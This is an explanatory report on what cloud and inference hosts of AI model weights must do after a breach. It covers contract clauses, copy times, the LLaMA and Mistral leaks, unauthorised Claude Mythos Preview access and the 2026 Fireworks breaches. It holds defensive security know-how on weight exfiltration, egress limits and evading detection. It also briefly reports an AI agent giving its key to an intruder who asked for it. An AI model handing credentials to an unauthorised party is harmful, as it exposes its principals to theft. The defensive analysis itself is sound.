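# What third-party hosts of frontier model weights must do after a breach

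## Who hosts model weights, and what a breach duty consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some of the companies that build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing from cloud companies and other suppliers, some of which rent from suppliers of their own. A break-in at any of these firms can expose the model itself. The supplier's contracts and a growing body of law determine what it must then do, how fast, and what it pays if it fails.

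A host has to protect the file containing a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that hold the result of its training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. That fits a simple calculation, since each number commonly takes two bytes and a model with a trillion of them therefore fills about two terabytes. A file that size is slow to download but fits on a portable drive.

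According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file needs only two other things to run the model: computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. By contrast, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

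Someone who steals a model's weights has everything needed to misuse the model, but not the data, code and staff needed to build its successor. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, therefore goes a little too far in calling access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that thieves could strip out a model's safeguards, and that they would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains an established company.

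### How weights come to sit on other companies' machines

A developer (the company that makes a model and owns its weights) may train the model on a rented cluster of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that someone else runs. The training software saves the weights at intervals in case a machine fails, so the cluster's storage holds partly trained copies as well as the final one. An intruder may find any of these copies worth stealing.

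Once the model is ready, a cloud company may sell access to it, as Amazon does with Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. The cloud company runs the model, and customers receive only its answers. RAND sees this as an opportunity for defence, because most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole weights file. A host can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers and resists copying. But customers expect the service to run around the clock, so the host cannot simply disconnect the machines.

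Inference is the work of producing answers from a trained model, and inference companies do it for businesses that do not want to manage chips themselves. One such company, Fireworks AI, offers hundreds of models together with the computing to run them, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. A customer can take a model whose weights are already public, train it further on its own data, and have the inference company run the result. The altered version is secret, and the "developer" who stands to lose it may be an ordinary software business.

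The last way weights can reach a third party is through outside evaluators and contractors. Some test a model before release and others help train it, but most need only to query it. Bengio and colleagues, however, mention full access for auditors as one safeguard before a developer publishes a model's weights.

Outsiders can gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, a group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from public release as too dangerous. According to 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg and others, the group located the model by combining automated searches for traces of unannounced models, data leaked from Mercor (a start-up involved in AI training), and the access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed that it was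 investigating. The published accounts describe people using the model, not copying it.

### From developer to host to sub-host

A host is any company that stores or runs another company's weights or data on machines it controls. A sub-host is a company from which the host itself rents. The chain runs like this:

Developer → host → sub-host

The chain can be longer, since a sub-host may rent its building or hardware from another firm. The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 involved a chain of this kind. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that in the second breach, intruders reached the company's development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them.

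A contract normally binds only the firms that sign it. The developer signs with the host and the host signs with the sub-host, so the developer usually has no contractual claim against the sub-host, even if the sub-host let the intruder in. The standard solution is a flow-down clause, which requires the host to impose the same duties on its suppliers.

Copying a notification duty word for word down the chain makes the time limits add up. If each firm has 72 hours from its own discovery to tell the next firm up, the sub-host and then the host may each use the full 72, and the developer may not hear of the breach until six days after the sub-host discovered it. Another tier would make it nine days. The parties can avoid this by giving lower tiers shorter limits, or by agreeing that the host is treated as knowing whatever the sub-host knows.

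Cloud companies and their customers also divide the work of preventing a breach, under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures what it brings, such as its passwords, access keys, settings and programs. How much each must secure depends on the service. A developer that rents bare machines must protect the operating system and everything above it. If it uses a managed service to run its model, it leaves nearly all of this to the host, including the logs that would reveal a theft.

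Security researchers have found failures on both sides of that boundary. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that Lasso Security found more than 1,600 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and run models. The tokens were on Hugging Face itself and on the code-sharing site GitHub, and their exposure put Microsoft, Google and others at risk. A host can scan for exposed tokens but cannot stop a customer from publishing its own.

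Flaws in a host's own systems can also expose customers' models, however careful those customers are with their keys. Researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the containers (software partitions) meant to confine the models, and reached other customers' private models and data. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", one of the researchers said in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The providers fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

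The division of responsibility helps settle who should have prevented a breach, but it is a poor guide to who must act afterwards. If a developer leaks its own key, the developer is at fault, but the host may still be the only party that can see where the intruder went and close the entry point. The duty to respond should therefore fall on whoever controls the machines, and fault can be decided later.

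### The public record on stolen weights

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta language model leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers and Mistral had shared its model with an early customer, and in each case someone on the receiving side apparently passed the file on. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding is consistent with RAND's count if "theft" means taking by an intruder and not a leak by someone who already had the file.

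Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier developer's weights between then and mid-November 2026, though several incidents are easy to mistake for one. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but Fortune (2026) reported that this did not expose the weights. After the Mythos incident a month later, a security specialist told Fortune (2026) that if some random online forum had got in, China already had. He may be right, but his claim is an inference about the skill of other attackers and doesn't show that anyone copied the weights.

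A duty that begins with a break-in would not ordinarily cover distillation, because the weights never leave the host. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. OpenAI had found up to 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and it linked a core group of those involved to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. But OpenAI also said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or breached a database, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

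The 2026 breaches at Fireworks may have given intruders access to model weights on the host's machines. The company told customers that intruders had reached "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, and Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data. No published report identifies the weights as a frontier developer's.

This record may offer little comfort. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. Alper wrote in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights had come to light. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally.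 His request suggests that the companies do not already publish these figures.

RAND's study also provides the usual five-level scale for rating how well an organisation protects its weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional criminals seeking easy targets. Level 3 should withstand crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the strongest of those agencies. The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 distinct attack methods, a count from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

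Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to defending against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly Level 3, while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A hosting contract therefore has to cover what happens if prevention fails.

### Containment, notification and recovery

A breach is unauthorised access to systems, data or weights, even if nobody can prove that anything was copied. After a breach, a host has three kinds of work to do. Containment means ending the intruder's access and stopping further copying. Notification means telling the customer, a regulator or the people affected. Recovery means restoring safe service, replacing what the host can replace, and checking that the intruder altered nothing.

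Hugging Face did all three in 2024, after it detected a possible intrusion into Spaces, the part of its platform where users run demonstrations. According to SC Media, the company contained the breach by revoking the exposed tokens, which made any stolen copies useless, but no host can disable a copied weights file this way. Hugging Face emailed affected users, reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, and published a notice. To recover, it rebuilt how Spaces stores its keys and removed tokens shared across whole organisations so that it could trace later access more easily. It hired outside forensic specialists to investigate.

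Containing the breach, giving notice and preserving evidence compete for the same few people and machines. The engineers who are shutting the intruder out are also the ones who know what a notice should contain. If they wipe a server to restore service, they may destroy the only record of what was taken. A promise to "respond promptly" is therefore of little use unless the clause also sets a deadline for each task.

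### The seven parts of a duty

Any breach duty, in a contract or in a statute, comes apart into the same seven pieces. A short invented clause contains all of them:

> If the Host suspects unauthorised access to a system that holds the Weights, it shall, within 24 hours of the first alert, cut off that access and tell the Developer's security officer, attaching the access logs. For each full day of delay the Host shall pay the Developer $100,000.

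| Part | Question | Answer in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event brings the duty into force? | Suspected access to a system that holds the weights |
| Clock start | From what moment does time run? | The first alert |
| Time limit | How long does the host have? | 24 hours |
| Required act | What must the host do? | Cut off the access and tell the developer |
| Recipient | Who must hear of it? | The developer's security officer |
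| Proof | What evidence must the host hand over? | The access logs |
| Remedy | What follows if the host fails? | $100,000 for each full day of delay |

The remedy here is liquidated damages, a sum the parties fix in advance so that the developer need not prove how much the delay cost it.

Small changes to one part of the duty can make the other parts ineffective. Suppose an alert sounds at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the host's analysts suspect an intruder at once, but the host waits until 2 p.m. on Monday to cut off the intruder's access and call the developer. The host has missed the deadline of 2 a.m. on Sunday by 36 hours and owes $100,000 for the one full day.

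Suppose the clock starts when the host confirms the intrusion, and its analysts do so at noon on Monday. The host has then acted within two hours and owes nothing, even though the intruder had access for the same weekend. If the trigger is confirmed exfiltration, meaning proof that someone copied the weights out, a host with poor logs may never come under the duty.

The clause does not settle whether the time limit starts with an alert at a sub-host, which could matter more than whether the limit is 24 or 48 hours. It also does not require any recovery, so a host could shut the intruder out, call the security officer, send the logs, and keep running a model that the intruder had tampered with, without owing any money.

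## What copying does to access keys, personal data and model weights

Companies that host AI models hold access keys, personal data and model weights. These differ a good deal in copyability, meaning how easily someone can copy an asset and how far the owner can undo the harm afterwards. A customer can replace a stolen key in minutes but may never be able to do anything about a stolen model, so a recovery clause has to distinguish between kinds of loss.

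| Question | Access key | Personal data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner make a stolen copy useless? | Yes, by revoking the key | Seldom: a bank can replace a card number, but nobody can replace a date of birth | No, unless the thief has only an encrypted copy |
| How long does copying take? | Under a second | Seconds to hours | Minutes to days |
| Does copying leave a trace? | Very little, until the thief uses the key | Entries in database and network logs, if the host keeps them | A very large outgoing transfer, if the host records traffic |
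| How fast does the copy lose value? | At once, on revocation | Over years, or never | Over months or years, as better models appear |

### Access keys

An access key is a short string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use a service. The service accepts the key from anyone, so a stolen copy works as well as the original until the company that issued the key revokes it, or stops accepting it. The rightful user then gets a new key. Security staff call this process rotation.

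Criminals now profit from the time between the theft of access and its revocation. In LLMjacking, they use stolen access to run large language models at the victim's expense. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a report on the practice on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Mandiant had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

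Much of this access goes to resellers. One of them, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million*. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. At that rate, roughly $120,000 an hour, a host that took 24 hours to warn its customer would add almost $3 million to the bill if nothing else stopped the calls.

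Jet Night also told its subscribers about several outages, which Google's researchers think probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. If so, revocation worked even after the keys had passed from a thief to a reseller who sold their use to the public.

No one can respond to a theft until they notice it, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, took about three weeks to notice one. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented Amazon machine in March 2026, and a flaw in the app had silently disabled the login page protecting them. An intruder found the machine, asked one of the agents for its key, and used credits worth about $600,000 over the next three weeks.

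METR lost no money because the developer had given it the credits for free. But this also meant that nobody was paying a bill that might have looked odd, and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages from their own large tests. The damage was limited because the stolen key opened only public models, and METR kept the keys to unreleased models behind separate barriers.

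Paying customers may not learn of the theft much sooner. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that bills arrive periodically, so a victim may not notice until the thief has used a great many tokens. Some thieves test stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert, but heavy use gives the company selling the model access plenty of evidence. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed the traffic. A host that meters every request can detect such a burst long before the customer is billed.

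Revoking a stolen key doesn't necessarily remove the intruder. Help Net Security describes intruders elsewhere who created hidden accounts, including one disguised as an internal billing tool. The person who took METR's key had also added their own login key to the machine, so METR cut off the researcher's access, stopped the machine, preserved a copy of its disk, replaced every key on the machine, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company whose models the intruder had been using. A contract that asks only for "revocation of affected credentials" would not require most of these steps.

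A host may also hold keys that it cannot revoke. Braintrust, which helps businesses test and monitor their AI systems, stored keys that its customers had obtained from AI providers. On 4 May 2026 it learned that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, and it emailed its customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. The email included signs of intrusion to look for and instructions for replacing keys. Braintrust had already locked the account and replaced its own internal keys, according to the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. But its customers' keys would keep working until the customers or their AI providers revoked them.

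When customers' keys are exposed, notifying those customers is part of containing the breach. At least one Braintrust customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage. Notice within one day is faster than the 72 hours many breach rules allow, but still slow when misused keys can cost a million dollars in eight hours. A host that stores other companies' keys needs a much shorter deadline, and it can meet one because it can tell customers to replace their keys before it finishes investigating.

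### Personal data

Copying personal data takes longer than copying a key, but an intruder may still finish before an analyst has opened the alert. A million customer records of two kilobytes each come to two gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The 2026 breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, was far larger. Intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including job candidates' profiles and personal information, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Mercor now faces several class actions, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company, but neither removes any copies the intruders made. Some personal data can be cancelled or changed like an access key. A bank can cancel a card, and a user can change a password. But a name,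 a work history or a medical record stays true, and a criminal can still use it years later.

Notifying people that their personal data was copied lets them watch their accounts and distrust a caller who knows a surprising amount about them, though it cannot disable the copy as it can a key. They can only take these precautions if the host can tell whose data the intruder took, which depends on its records. METR's second scare, in May 2026, shows why such records matter. METR had accidentally left open a route to unpublished test data, and hackers had probed that address. It was able to examine the evidence and conclude that they had not found the flaw or read anything private. A host without logs could only have warned everyone or hoped that nothing had been taken.

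Stolen information can also become useful in ways nobody expected when it was stolen. Tom's Hardware reports that the Mercor data that led a group to Claude Mythos Preview concerned how Anthropic named and stored earlier models. A host that classifies stolen files as "sensitive" or "harmless" in the first hours will sometimes be wrong.

### How long weights take to copy

The time needed to copy a weights file is its size divided by the transfer rate. File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits. A byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

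| Transfer rate | Time to copy one terabyte | Full copies possible in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 324 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 32 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | None (about a third of the file) |

A two-terabyte file takes twice as long. Real transfers stall and share the line with other traffic, so these times are the minimum a thief would need.

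A common time limit for notification is 72 hours. A host could meet it while an intruder copied the weights file 32 times, and one copy is enough. A notification limit is therefore no substitute for a containment limit, which for weights has to be minutes or hours. Even a good containment limit runs only from when somebody notices the intrusion. An intruder who stayed hidden for three weeks, as METR's did, could take two full copies at only 10 megabits a second.

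### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The Meta and Mistral leaks give an idea of what owners can do once the weights are out. Meta had shared its language model LLaMA with approved researchers. In early March 2023, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download pieces also pass them on. According to CyberScoop, the model was soon available through various torrents.

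shawwn (2023), an independent AI researcher who goes by that name online, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge that he later published. He began downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. While he waited he looked through the files that had already arrived, and one of them contained the original download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked. It delivered the weights straight from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second, at which rate the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights of two bytes each, takes about ten minutes.

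After shawwn told everyone, Meta shut off the link, the only source it controlled, within two hours, which is faster than most breach laws require any action. But shawwn still had his copy. That same night he uploaded it to a storage service that didn't charge for outgoing data, and 90 minutes later anyone could download the model from there. He said the transfer fees would ordinarily have run to thousands of dollars. His account is the only detailed one and he plainly enjoyed telling it, but the order of events is easy to believe.

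Meta then turned to takedown requests. On 20 March, two weeks after shawwn gave his interview, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub through an agent about his download script. GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories, the original and its copies. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. The requests removed a convenient way of finding the model and made reputable sites more careful, but they did not affect the torrents or the copies on people's own computers.

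Meta may have been able to identify the leaker. Shawwn assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved person. If so, Meta could look up whose link was in the torrent. That would help with discipline or a lawsuit but would not retrieve the leaked copies of the model.

Mistral, a French developer, responded more leniently to a leak in January 2024. A user called "Miqu Dev" had posted a strong, unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, and people noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file, and the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify it. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might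 consider attribution" but didn't ask for the files to be removed, and they were still there when VentureBeat published its story.

Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. It didn't stop people from using the model. In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion under his comment, one user asked whether the leaker had shrunk the model to remove the mark, and another replied that Mistral had distributed it in that form. A third pointed out that people had already converted the file back to a larger format several times. A watermark can't prevent people from using a leaked copy, but it can provide evidence for a claim against whoever leaked it, so a developer has good reason to give each host a differently marked copy.

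Neither leak involved a break-in at a host, but a host whose customer's weights appeared on a torrent would be in the same position as Meta, with the same few options. Meta and Mistral knew about their leaks because the leakers published the models. A state agency or competitor that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so the theft could go unnoticed.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview without a copy

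The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was more like the theft of an access key. According to The Next Web, the group reached the model through what Anthropic described as one of its "third-party vendor environments", and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended further. The group apparently had no copy of the weights, so every request had to run on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, and they could refuse further requests.

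*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June led to the shutdown of some versions of Mythos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs. Nobody could have cut off only some of these users if they had all held the weights.

Still, the April group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg reported on it, according to Fortune. It had apparently avoided notice by making only harmless requests, such as for simple websites. An owner can withdraw access only from users it knows about, so the logs matter as much here as they do for keys. Withdrawing access also doesn't remove any answers the group saved on its members' computers.

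### Are copied weights really beyond recovery?

A person with a stolen weights file is in much the same position as a person who has downloaded a model that its developer published. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that, for published models, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one, which is a strong reason to treat copied weights as lost for good. In some circumstances, though, a thief ends up with less than a working, valuable model.

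#### Compressed and partial copies

Compression makes it unlikely that the file's size would force a thief to settle for something inferior. A weight that normally takes two bytes can often fit into half a byte, which shrinks a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes and cuts the copying time at one gigabit a second from 2.2 hours to 33 minutes. Compressing the weights on the host's machines would take computing power and might attract attention. But the thief may not need to, because hosts often keep compressed versions, which are cheaper to run.

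Compression loses some of the model's quality, and converting the file back to a larger format doesn't restore it. The Mistral leak suggests the loss may be small. The Decoder reported that in early tests the compressed model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly published model, on most measures.

Interrupting a copy halfway is more promising. A language model produces each word by passing numbers through a long series of layers, and a file missing half of them will usually produce nonsense. A host that cuts the connection at 60 per cent has probably prevented the theft of a working model, provided that the intruder cannot come back for the rest. There are two exceptions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to build a model, so even part of a file might teach a competitor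 something. And a business that has adapted a public model may store only its changes, in a separate file of perhaps 200 megabytes. An intruder can copy that file in under two seconds and download the rest of the model publicly. If a host such as Fireworks reports the loss of "incomplete models", it is therefore hard to judge how serious the loss is.

#### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a protected system. It can give the host time to notice a theft before the thief has finished, though it cannot recover data already taken. Egress limits suit AI models especially well because the weights are far larger than the text the models produce. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a machine that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief would need 289 days to copy out a terabyte. Even if the host allowed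 ten times that rate, to accommodate formatting and bursts of traffic, the theft would take 29 days.

A cap on outgoing data protects a large service less. A thousand such machines together send out 40 megabytes a second in normal use, and an intruder who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte in about seven hours. A single cap on the whole building may therefore achieve little, and the host also has to prevent an intruder from spreading the file across many machines. The host must enforce the cap on equipment the intruder doesn't control, and it needs another way to move weights when it has a good reason to, such as when a new model arrives. A network cap doesn't stop an insider who copies the weights to a portable drive. For theft over the network, any sensible cap written into a contract turns a theft that takes minutes into one that takes days, which gives people time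 to respond.

Egress records, which log how much data left each machine, are also the most likely evidence of copying. A host can check whether an intruder altered a file by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. Copying doesn't alter the file, so a matching checksum shows only that the original is intact. With egress records, the host may be able to show that a terabyte could not have left.

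#### Encryption

Encrypted weights look like random numbers to anyone without the key. If an intruder takes only the encrypted file, the developer can make it permanently useless by encrypting its own copy under a new key and then destroying every copy of the old one. The intruder still has the file, but this is as close as weights come to being revocable.

Encryption protects copied files only if the thief hasn't already found the key. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so an intruder can copy it as quickly as an access key, and limits on outbound data won't prevent that. After a breach, the important evidence is therefore the record of who requested the key, from which machine, and when.

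Weights are harder to protect while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but the machine must decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an intruder on that machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that is closed to all other software on the machine, including the operating system, and to the host's own administrators. Before the weights arrive, the processor sends the developer a signed statement of what software is running there. The developer's key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if the check passes. RAND recommended the technique for protecting weights in use in its 2024 study.

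A developer with this arrangement doesn't have to rely entirely on the host to respond to a breach. If it learns of one, it can refuse to release the key again, so no more machines can load the model. The host may still have to stop machines that have already loaded it. The protected area isn't perfectly safe either. The software inside it handles readable weights, so a bug in that software can leak them, and someone who can physically tamper with the hardware may find another way in. If the host wrote the software, as is usual in a managed service, the developer also has to trust the host's code.

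#### Loss of value

Stolen weights don't improve, so they lose value as other models get better. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that pace continued, a model that took $80 million of computing to train could be matched two years later for about $10 million. A competitor would therefore save $80 million of computing by stealing the weights right after training, but only about $10 million by stealing them two years later.

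A stolen model becomes less useful more slowly than it sounds, because its usefulness depends on what else the thief could get. Mensch called the leaked Mistral model old, and it was by Mistral's standards, but it was still one of the best models that anyone outside the company could download. A copy can even become more useful for a while. In the first days after the LLaMA leak, many people thought the model was poor. Then shawwn changed some settings in the program that generated its text and decided that the model was close to the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

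A model's age also matters less when the worry is misuse. A model that can help somebody break into a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model comes out, unless the hospital has fixed its software by then.

For commercial theft, though, delay helps even when it doesn't prevent the theft, because the weights lose value over time. At 40 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than nine months. If the historical trend held, the computing needed to match the model would fall by more than half in that time. The developer might well have replaced the model too, and the thief would have to start again to get the new one.

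## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Intruders broke into the inference company Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. The second began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines a day later. Several customers lost data, including Uber (ride-hailing), Notion (software for notes and documents) and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in AI assistant). From their statements, we can work out how long some of them waited for a warning and how much of it was correct.

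Many other AI platforms were attacked around the same time as Fireworks. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The intruders mostly targeted environment variables, settings where a platform stores its customers' passwords and access keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms, and too little evidence to attribute the attacks to a single group. Fireworks linked its first breach to a criminal group that makes money from stolen AI access.

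### Whose models Fireworks held

Fireworks runs openly published models, such as Meta's Llama series and DeepSeek, and lets customers adapt them (Observer, *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype*, 2026). The company says adapted models produced 95 per cent of the tokens it served in July 2026 (SVDaily, *Fireworks Explodes With $1.5 Billion Round*, 2026). The intruders may therefore have copied customers' versions of public models, but nobody has reported that they found a leading laboratory's frontier weights.

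For a customer of this kind, losing the training data may be worse than losing the model. Lin Qiao, Fireworks' chief executive, told Observer that some customers retrain their models every few hours, so a stolen copy would soon fall behind. A thief with the data can download the public model and repeat the training, then do so again when a better public model comes out. With a frontier developer, a thief gains more from the finished weights than from the data, because training a frontier model is so expensive.

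### The first breach

On 6 October Fireworks noticed that someone was using its internal credentials to read the environment variables of model evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks told affected customers between 7 and 9 October, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, and published its first bulletin on 9 October. The bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic (the requests sent to models and their responses).

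Uber learned of the breach on 9 October, after the intruders had taken the data. Uber's investigation dated the attack to 7 October, according to ITPro, which draws on a notice that Uber had to file with Iowa's Attorney General. The intruders used Fireworks' credentials to enter a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work. They took images of driver's licences, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

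By those dates, someone could still use stolen credentials to open Uber's storage a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse. The actual gap is uncertain because the two dates may come from different time zones. Fireworks is based in California, where 5 p.m. on 6 October is already 7 October in Coordinated Universal Time, which many computer logs use. If Uber took its date from such a log, the theft could have happened within minutes of the discovery, or even before it. If it happened on the afternoon of 7 October in California, Fireworks had had most of a day to shut the intruders out and had not done so.

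Fireworks may also have revoked one credential and missed another. Environment variables hold further keys, and an intruder who has copied them no longer needs the first credential. Containing this kind of breach means revoking that credential and every key it could read, including keys to storage on other companies' systems. A clause that only requires the host to secure "its own systems" would not cover a breach like Uber's, in which the data was taken from storage on another company's systems.

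Uber could not easily have detected the theft on its own. It had alerts on the storage area, but they did not trigger because the intruders used valid credentials and an approved route. A customer that gives its host standing access depends on the host to warn it of a breach, because the customer's own alerts treat the host's credentials as legitimate.

Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks immediately after being warned, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* reports, based on Uber's notice to California's Attorney General, that Uber had established by 13 October that the intruders had accessed drivers' personal information.

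Fireworks corrected its public account on 9 November, a month after the first bulletin. Its investigation had found that the first breach also exposed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are passwords, keys and similar credentials. The billing records included addresses, invoices and account balances but no card numbers, which Fireworks doesn't store. A customer would need to know whether "incomplete" describes a half-trained model, which may still work quite well, or a file with parts missing.

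A company's statement that it has found no evidence means little unless the company also says where it looked. Three days into the investigation, Fireworks could not have looked everywhere. Its first bulletin may have been honest, since Uber's security team oversaw the storage area and may have held the records of what the intruders read there. But a customer who took the bulletin as reassurance would have put off checking its own logs.

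Northflank, another of the platforms attacked that autumn, gave a more useful first notice. After Wiz alerted it on 30 October, it asked customers to assume that the intruders had all their environment variables and to replace every credential, according to Infobae. Some customers later reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank could give this advice before it had investigated, and an unaffected customer would have lost only the time spent replacing keys. This approach works less well for personal data. If Uber had assumed the worst on 9 October, it would have had to alarm every driver whose details might have been in the storage area.

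### The second breach

On 23 October a security incident hit the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day intruders used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. Fireworks says it detected and stopped the attack the same day, and that since 25 October it has seen no further successful access to the platform its customers use.

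Containment came within a day, too late to protect the data. Greig reports that the intruders reached internal Fireworks data, billing records, payment history, datasets and "other AI-related data". According to Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of them with customer data. Accounts differ on which breach exposed model weights. Inc. Russia lists the weights with the second breach, while Claims Journal ties the "incomplete models" to the first.

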